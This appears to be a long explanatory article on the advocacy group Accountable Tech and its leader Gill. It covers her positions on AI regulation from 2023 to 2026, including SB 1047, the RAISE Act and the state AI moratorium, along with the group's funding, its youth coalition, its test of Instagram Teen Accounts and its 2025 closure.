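The framework has two large gaps. It sets no threshold for approval, so it is unclear how many false medical answers would be too many. The FDA can weigh a drug's benefits against its risks for a particular illness, but people use a chatbot for thousands of purposes. It is also unclear who would grant approval. The groups wrote that they were "not necessarily" calling for an FDA for AI, and Winters said they were not endorsing a new regulator. But requiring approval before release means someone must have the power to refuse it.

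### Would the rules protect large firms?

Critics of AI licensing argued that it would delay useful products and help the companies it was meant to restrain. A large developer can pay for months of testing and paperwork, while a start-up may run out of money before it can sell anything. Techdirt's *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat* made this argument about Altman's proposals in 2023, and The Conversation warned that a new agency could fall under the industry's influence.

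The three groups shared part of this concern. They wrote that complicated auditing schemes tend to "further empower industry leaders" and overburden small businesses, which was one reason they preferred simple prohibitions. A start-up that doesn't sell emotion recognition spends almost nothing to comply with a ban on it. The limits on cloud providers would also have weakened the largest firms directly.

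This is a good answer for the prohibitions but a poor one for approval before release. Drug approval costs so much that small biotechnology firms often sell their discoveries to large manufacturers or partner with them, and AI approval could have a similar effect. On delay, the groups conceded that AI rules must be "much faster-moving and more elastic" than drug rules, but did not explain how a regulator would do this. A size threshold would have helped with both problems, and California legislators later used one.

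### Gill's response to Washington, 2023 to 2024

In the autumn of 2023, former President Barack Obama put the framework on a public reading list about AI, according to EPIC. Days earlier, President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI. Accountable Tech applauded the order but thought it had gaps, and in December it joined 16 other groups in asking the White House to address AI's effects on the climate.

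Congress moved more slowly. Chuck Schumer, by then the Senate majority leader, spent much of 2023 holding closed-door "Insight Forums" with technology executives, researchers and advocates. On May 15, 2024, he and three other senators published a roadmap for AI legislation. It called for $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research, along with privacy legislation, transparency requirements and protection from discrimination, according to Mintz's *Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda* (2024).

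Schumer had been an ally in the tax fight, but Gill called his forums "a dream scenario for the tech industry" in Accountable Tech's *Statement on Senator Schumer's AI Roadmap* (2024). She argued that the roadmap was concrete about the industry's priorities but vague about inequality, elections and AI's demand for energy. The roadmap supports her, since it gives a specific research budget but describes harms in general language. Civil rights groups made similar complaints, and even some participants criticized the closed-door process, as Tech Policy Press reported.

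Gill was milder that August, when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary, and the institute could not block a model. She told VentureBeat that giving regulators more insight would make products "better and safer", but that the companies had to follow through. Accountable Tech's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner with US AI Safety Institute* (2024) also reports this point. As in July 2023, she would accept a voluntary step as long as nobody treated it as a replacement for law.

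### The veto of SB 1047

California came closest to the kind of law she wanted. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train to test them before release and hire outside auditors. The bill was meant to prevent extreme harms, such as attacks on critical infrastructure and the development of chemical, nuclear or biological weapons, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

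In Accountable Tech's *Statement on Advancement of California’s Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2024), issued when the State Assembly passed SB 1047 that August, Gill argued for the bill largely by citing disinformation, deepfakes and the impersonation of candidates. The bill would have done little about any of these. Her broader argument, that voluntary commitments should not be relied on, fitted it much better.

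Accountable Tech collected more than 7,300 signatures on a petition to Governor Gavin Newsom and directed over 550 emails and nearly 100 calls to his office in the final days. Supporters of the bill counted more than 4,000 calls that month, so the group was a modest part of the campaign.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill* reports that he argued a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also argued that it might hold back useful innovation. Nancy Pelosi, another ally from the tax fight, thanked him for protecting "small entrepreneurs and academia", according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The $100 million threshold would have exempted nearly all small developers, but some feared the bill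 would lead large companies to stop sharing models that start-ups and academics built on.

In Accountable Tech's *Statement on Gov. Newsom’s Veto of California’s Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2024), Gill called the veto "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies" and said that Newsom had "caved to industry pressure". Meta, OpenAI and Google had opposed the bill, but Anthropic had concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Elon Musk had supported it. A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

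### Trump's repeal of Biden's order

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025. Gill said in Accountable Tech's *Statement on President Trump’s Repeal of White House Order on AI* (2025) that protections against AI fraud, discrimination and unsafe medical tools would "disappear". She warned that developers would no longer have to test for or report the cyber and physical dangers of "dual-use" models, which can be used for both civilian and harmful purposes.

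Gill was right that the government lost a source of information about advanced AI when Trump revoked the order, but she overstated the immediate loss of protection for ordinary people. Fortune (2025) identified one major part of the order that was still in force, the duty to share details of the most powerful models with the government. Much of the rest had directed agencies to study AI's effects, and they had largely finished. The laws against fraud and discrimination also remained, as the framework's first principle implied they would.

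### The state AI moratorium

As the federal government pulled back from regulating AI, states became the main source of new rules. In May 2025 House Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing their own AI laws. They put it in the budget bill that extended the tax cuts Gill had fought in 2017.

In a May 13 post, Accountable Tech urged supporters to call Congress (Accountable Tech, 2025). In early June it organized a petition with the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and the consumer organization Public Citizen. According to The Markup (2025), senators meanwhile weakened the proposal by cutting it to five years and applying it only to states that wanted a share of $500 million in new federal funding.

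On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, and Trump signed the bill without it three days later, as Inside Privacy reported. Gill called the vote "a critical victory for tech safety" in Accountable Tech's *Statement on Senate’s Rejection of AI Moratorium* (2025) and said the group had joined dozens of organizations to generate thousands of calls and messages.

The margin makes opposition look firmer than it was, because Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Republican governors such as Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas had also opposed the moratorium, and in a Republican Senate they probably had more influence than the petition.

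Gill warned that the fight was "far from over", and efforts to override state AI laws continued. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that proposed to challenge these laws and replace them with a national framework, according to Human Rights Watch's *Trump Administration Takes Aim at AI Accountability Laws* (2025). In June 2026, members of Congress released a bipartisan framework that would temporarily override many state laws, Fortune (2026) reported.

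### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, was the kind of state law that the moratorium would have put at risk. It required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents. Its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, told IAPP that it largely copied the voluntary commitments companies had made under Biden and at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The act therefore fit Gill's argument that such promises should become law, but it required much less than the Zero Trust framework because companies would not need a regulator's approval to release a model.

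In her statement for Accountable Tech (2025), Gill said the bill would hold AI companies to standards that were "commonplace in other industries" and urged Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it. The technology trade association CCIA (2025) asked Hochul to veto it, arguing that developers would become liable for other people's misuse of their models.

Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after Accountable Tech had closed. The final version largely matched California's law, according to Tech:NYC's *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025). The Tech Oversight Project (2025), another advocacy group, celebrated a win over "big-money opposition from Big Tech super PACs". The spending continued after the signing, and Fortune (2026) reported that Leading the Future, a political group backed by AI investors and executives, was working against Bores in his run for Congress.

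### Did Gill worry about catastrophic AI risk?

Gill's support for SB 1047 put her on the same side as AI safety advocates, many of whom fear that advanced AI could kill very large numbers of people or escape human control. Her own views on these risks are harder to establish.

In the Zero Trust framework, the three groups accused industry leaders of having "played up the long-term threat of human extinction" to look responsible while they delayed regulation. But they also used the industry's warnings to support their own case, arguing that companies that talked of extinction could hardly ask for blind trust. Elsewhere they mentioned existential risk as a reason to consider rules like those for drugs, though they never estimated how likely it was.

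Gill became somewhat more willing to talk about extreme risks over time. In 2023 she talked mainly about elections and democracy. In her statement on the SB 1047 veto, she first listed AI's threats to "democracy, civil rights, and the environment", then added an "unknown potential for other catastrophic harms". In January 2025 she raised cyber and physical threats, and in June she praised the RAISE Act for requiring plans to avoid "catastrophic disasters".

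These remarks show that Gill accepted severe harm as a good reason to regulate AI, but not that she expected it. She didn't mention extinction or a loss of human control in any of them, and it is also normal for a bill's supporters to use its vocabulary. Most likely, she backed these bills because they made companies accountable to the public, which she had wanted from social media companies since 2020, and used catastrophic risk as an additional argument.

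### The federal bills of late 2026

By December 2026, Congress was considering proposals closer to the framework than anything it had discussed in 2023. Transformer, a publication about AI, compared the three main ones that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place, and none had passed.

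Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to the framework's third principle because it would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which the three groups had not proposed. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is further from that principle because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

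All three would settle who does the approving or blocking, which the framework had left open. But they concentrate on the most advanced models, while the framework also covered ordinary hiring software, predictive policing and advertising. Transformer describes nothing in them like the framework's ban on cloud providers owning AI products.

There is no evidence that the sponsors drew on Accountable Tech's work. The group had closed more than a year earlier, and it was not alone in proposing approval before release. Altman, for example, had proposed licensing in 2023.

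## Who funded Accountable Tech, and why did it close in 2025?

Accountable Tech was legally part of larger nonprofits. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Shape-Shifting DC Dark Money Group Disguising Liberal Campaigns Across the Country* cites corporate records showing that it was a registered trade name of the North Fund, a Washington nonprofit founded in 2018. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that it was also a project of the New Venture Fund. Both funds were fiscal sponsors, like the Sixteen Thirty Fund in Gill's tax campaign, and a company called Arabella Advisors managed all three.

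Advocacy groups often pair two sponsors like these because tax law treats them differently. The New Venture Fund is a charity, so donors can deduct their gifts, but it may do only limited lobbying and can't take sides in elections. The North Fund has the same legal status as the Sixteen Thirty Fund, so it can lobby and campaign more freely, but its donors get no deduction. With both, a group can lobby through the North Fund and use charitable money for research and public education.

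The best-documented donor is the Ford Foundation. Its grant record, *New Venture Fund*, lists $200,000 approved in October 2023 for the group's charitable side, the Accountable Tech Education Fund. The grant was for a year of organizing labor, climate and other advocates to press for AI governance. That December, Accountable Tech signed a joint letter about AI and the climate, which fits this purpose well.

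In September 2020, Accountable Tech announced $250,000 of advertising, more than Ford later gave it for a full year. So it had substantial backing from the beginning, before Ford's grant, but it is unclear from whom. It also asked the public for donations. In a spring 2025 fundraising email, Gill wrote that supporters had sent nearly 36,700 letters and calls to lawmakers in states under full Democratic control, asking for stronger privacy and safety laws, and she asked for money to keep up the pressure.

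The amount such appeals raised and the group's total budget are unknown because a sponsored project does not file its own public tax return.

### The "dark money" charge

Critics use the term "dark money" for political spending by groups that don't name their donors. The Free Beacon, a conservative news site, applied it to the North Fund during the 2022 midterm campaign. The site wrote that "none of these groups actually exist," referring to Accountable Tech, an Arizona racial justice group, and a Wisconsin group that was running television ads against a Republican senator.

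That is true only in the legal sense, since Accountable Tech had named leaders and employees and did the work it put its name to. But the Free Beacon had a fair point about appearances. The group called itself "a small nonprofit," and few readers would have guessed that it belonged to an organization with $66 million in revenue.

More than 93 percent of the revenue the North Fund reported for 2020 came from donors who gave over $1 million. The fund had to disclose the size of these gifts but not who made them. Americans for Public Trust, a watchdog group critical of the fund, compared other nonprofits' grant records and traced $19.3 million to the Sixteen Thirty Fund and more than $11 million to the New Venture Fund. That is nearly half the total, but neither of those funds names its donors, so the group could not trace the money further. The figures cover every North Fund project, including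 a campaign for Washington, D.C., statehood, so they don't show how much Accountable Tech received.

The North Fund declined to discuss its funding relationships or trade names. It told the Washington Free Beacon that it "follows all disclosure requirements" on donors and grantees. The Free Beacon's article includes no reply from Accountable Tech.

The fund's answer seems correct, since US law doesn't require most nonprofits to name their donors publicly, and groups on the right use the same rules. But it doesn't address the complaint that these rules let wealthy donors pay for campaigns without the public knowing. That secrecy was especially awkward for a group that wanted AI companies to file their safety records in a public federal database. "Dark money" is a reasonable description of how the North Fund operated, but it is less accurate for the Ford grant, which anyone can look up. Secrecy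 about donors also isn't evidence that they chose the group's positions.

### Design It For Us

Critics made a similar charge against Design It For Us, a coalition of young activists that Accountable Tech supported. It began in 2022 as a campaign for California's age-appropriate design code. The Washington Examiner's *Democratic-tied dark money network Arabella Advisors behind ‘youth’ tech lobbying groups* reports that Accountable Tech helped launch the coalition with the Log Off Movement, a youth group concerned with social media's effects. InfluenceWatch credits activists from Log Off and another youth group, Tech(nically) Politics, which is compatible with the Examiner's account.

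The campaign became a standing coalition with a five-part policy platform in March 2023, according to The Up and Up's *This is an attempt to protect the next generation*. It aimed to give young people a say in laws about their online safety and privacy. It supported design codes in several states and the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill that would require platforms to take reasonable care to avoid design features that endanger minors. It opposed banning TikTok.

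The first co-chairs of Design It For Us were Emma Lembke, who had founded Log Off and testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee that February, and Zamaan Qureshi, who had worked for the Real Facebook Oversight Board, a campaign group critical of Facebook. Arielle Geismar later led the coalition with Qureshi, and GW Magazine's *Screen Protector* describes an advisory board made up entirely of students and recent graduates. *Testimony of Zamaan Qureshi* (2025) reports more than 200 members by February 2025. The coalition's website, in *We’re demanding a better online world for everyone*, has put the number at 330, across 37 states.

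The Daily Caller News Foundation questioned whether young people really ran the Design It For Us coalition. The coalition became a trade name of the North Fund on March 1, 2023, and the news organization pointed out that the coalition had little presence on Twitter or Instagram before then but posted several times a day afterward. This is weak evidence of a takeover, because the coalition was founded that month and would have started posting more anyway.

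The staff links are better evidence that it depended on Accountable Tech. Alison Rice was the group's youth initiatives campaign manager in August 2023, and she wrote in *Tech accountability victories through kids safety* (Rice, 2023) that she spent most of her time working with young leaders. Qureshi also became a campaigns associate at Accountable Tech while remaining co-chair, according to a news item in Accountable Tech's *Biden’s tech and telecom enforcers to face a hostile House GOP*.

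So "youth-led" accurately described who ran Design It For Us, but not how much professional help it had. On its website, the group said only that "an array of youth-led organizations and advisors" supported it. In 2023 it also received a grant from the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, whose donors included the Omidyar Network and the foundation of Prince Harry and Meghan Markle.

### Testing Instagram's Teen Accounts

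The two groups' best-known joint project was a test of Instagram's Teen Accounts. Meta had introduced these in September 2024 with default settings meant to limit screen time, "sensitive" content and messages from strangers.

Five members of Design It For Us, aged 18 to 22, each set up a new account as a fictional teenager. The fictional teenagers varied in age, gender and interests. Over two weeks between March 10 and May 4, 2025, the testers scrolled for up to an hour a day, liked, saved and commented on posts as they normally would, and kept daily logs. Accountable Tech provided strategic and operational support, according to The Washington Post's *Gen Z users and a dad tested Instagram Teen Accounts* (2025).

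Accountable Tech's *Scary Feeds* (2025) summarizes the results:

- Instagram recommended sexual content to all five accounts.
- It recommended content about body image or disordered eating to four.
- Four of the five testers had distressing experiences.
- Only one account received any educational recommendations.

Some protections worked. The accounts were private by default, and Instagram restricted who could message or tag them. But two testers never got the promised reminder to close the app after an hour, and one received a notification late at night.

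Meta called the report "manufactured" and the testers biased, and it told The Washington Post that some of the flagged posts were unobjectionable. It also argued that the report had identified only 61 sensitive items, less than 0.3 percent of what the testers had probably seen. For that percentage to be right, the testers would have had to see at least 20,000 posts, or about one every 12 seconds if every tester used the full hour every day. That is possible with short videos, but the estimate looks high. The 61 items also amount to nearly one per account per day, which many parents would not consider rare.

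The small sample is a bigger problem than Meta's percentage suggests. Saheb Gulati, a high school senior in Sacramento, counted at least 28 videos describing sexual acts on one account. If those are among the 61, that account produced nearly half of them. All five accounts were Teen Accounts, so the tests can't show whether the settings reduced such content compared with an ordinary account. The testers' likes and comments may also have influenced what Instagram recommended.

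Geoffrey Fowler, the Post columnist who wrote the story, partly addressed this last problem by repeating the test without liking, saving or commenting on anything. Within ten minutes Instagram showed him a video celebrating a man who had passed out drunk, and alcohol and nicotine products eventually appeared in as many as one in five videos. 5Rights, the charity that had promoted Britain's design code, had also reported sexual content on Teen Accounts in April. These results make it hard to dismiss the five accounts as a fluke, but they don't show how often a typical teenager sees such material.

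Accountable Tech's press release, *Instagram Teen Accounts Recommend Body Shaming, Hateful, and Sexual Content* (2025), went further than the evidence. It called the findings a "direct violation" of Meta's promise, but Meta had promised only that teenagers would be "even less likely" to be recommended sensitive content. The report's summary had a more careful conclusion, that the accounts "do not always live up to" the promise.

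Gill said in the release that Teen Accounts had "always been about PR, not protecting kids". Her evidence was that Meta announced them a day before a House committee was due to consider the Kids Online Safety Act. Meta denied that it was trying to head off regulation. The timing does look deliberate, but Meta could have wanted both to avoid a law and to improve its product. Meta gave Fowler no evidence that the accounts had improved teenagers' well-being, so the test at least showed how little outsiders could check.

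### The closure

Accountable Tech announced on August 14, 2025, that it would wind down after five years. It said on Bluesky that it wanted to concentrate resources on Design It For Us. Its final posts were on August 28.

Little in the group's public work that year suggested it was about to close. In her spring fundraising email, Gill wrote "we're just getting started" and described "big plans" to work with allies on state privacy laws. In June and July the group was campaigning for New York's RAISE Act and against the state AI moratorium. Fundraising emails are usually optimistic, however, so this one is weak evidence of when Gill and her colleagues began to consider closing.

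The stated reason is plausible. The group had been most successful with laws to protect children online, and the coalition already had its own leaders and members. It is less clear why supporting the coalition meant closing Accountable Tech rather than shrinking it. A lack of money might explain this, but the decision to concentrate resources elsewhere isn't evidence that the group had run out.

Arabella Advisors later broke up. A new company, Sunflower, took over its administrative services for nonprofits, with the New Venture Fund as lead investor, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. That account doesn't connect the change to Accountable Tech.

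### After August 2025

Design It For Us announced in its year-end email that it had become an independent organization in 2025. It is unclear whether this meant leaving the North Fund or only operating without Accountable Tech. The email gave the same New York post office box that Accountable Tech had used.

The email credited supporters with helping to pass Vermont's design code, California's AI safety law SB 53, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. Only SB 53 became law after Accountable Tech closed. The coalition probably had little influence on the federal act, because the House passed it by 409 votes to 2. Its support for SB 53 shows that it kept working on AI as well as social media.

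The coalition also trained young organizers through a State Organizing Academy and joined protests at an Apple store and outside Meta's New York office. After a campus tour, it published a Declaration of Digital Rights. Children and Screens, a research nonprofit, says the declaration came from polling college students about their values and what they wanted to change online. In another email, Qureshi announced the coalition's support for two bipartisan bills to weaken Apple's and Google's control over app stores. Qureshi has since become its director of campaigns and policy, according to EPIC's *Zamaan Qureshi*.

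No reliable source shows what Gill has done since August 2025, and her profiles in Accountable Tech's *About Our Leadership* and at Tech Policy Press still list her old title.
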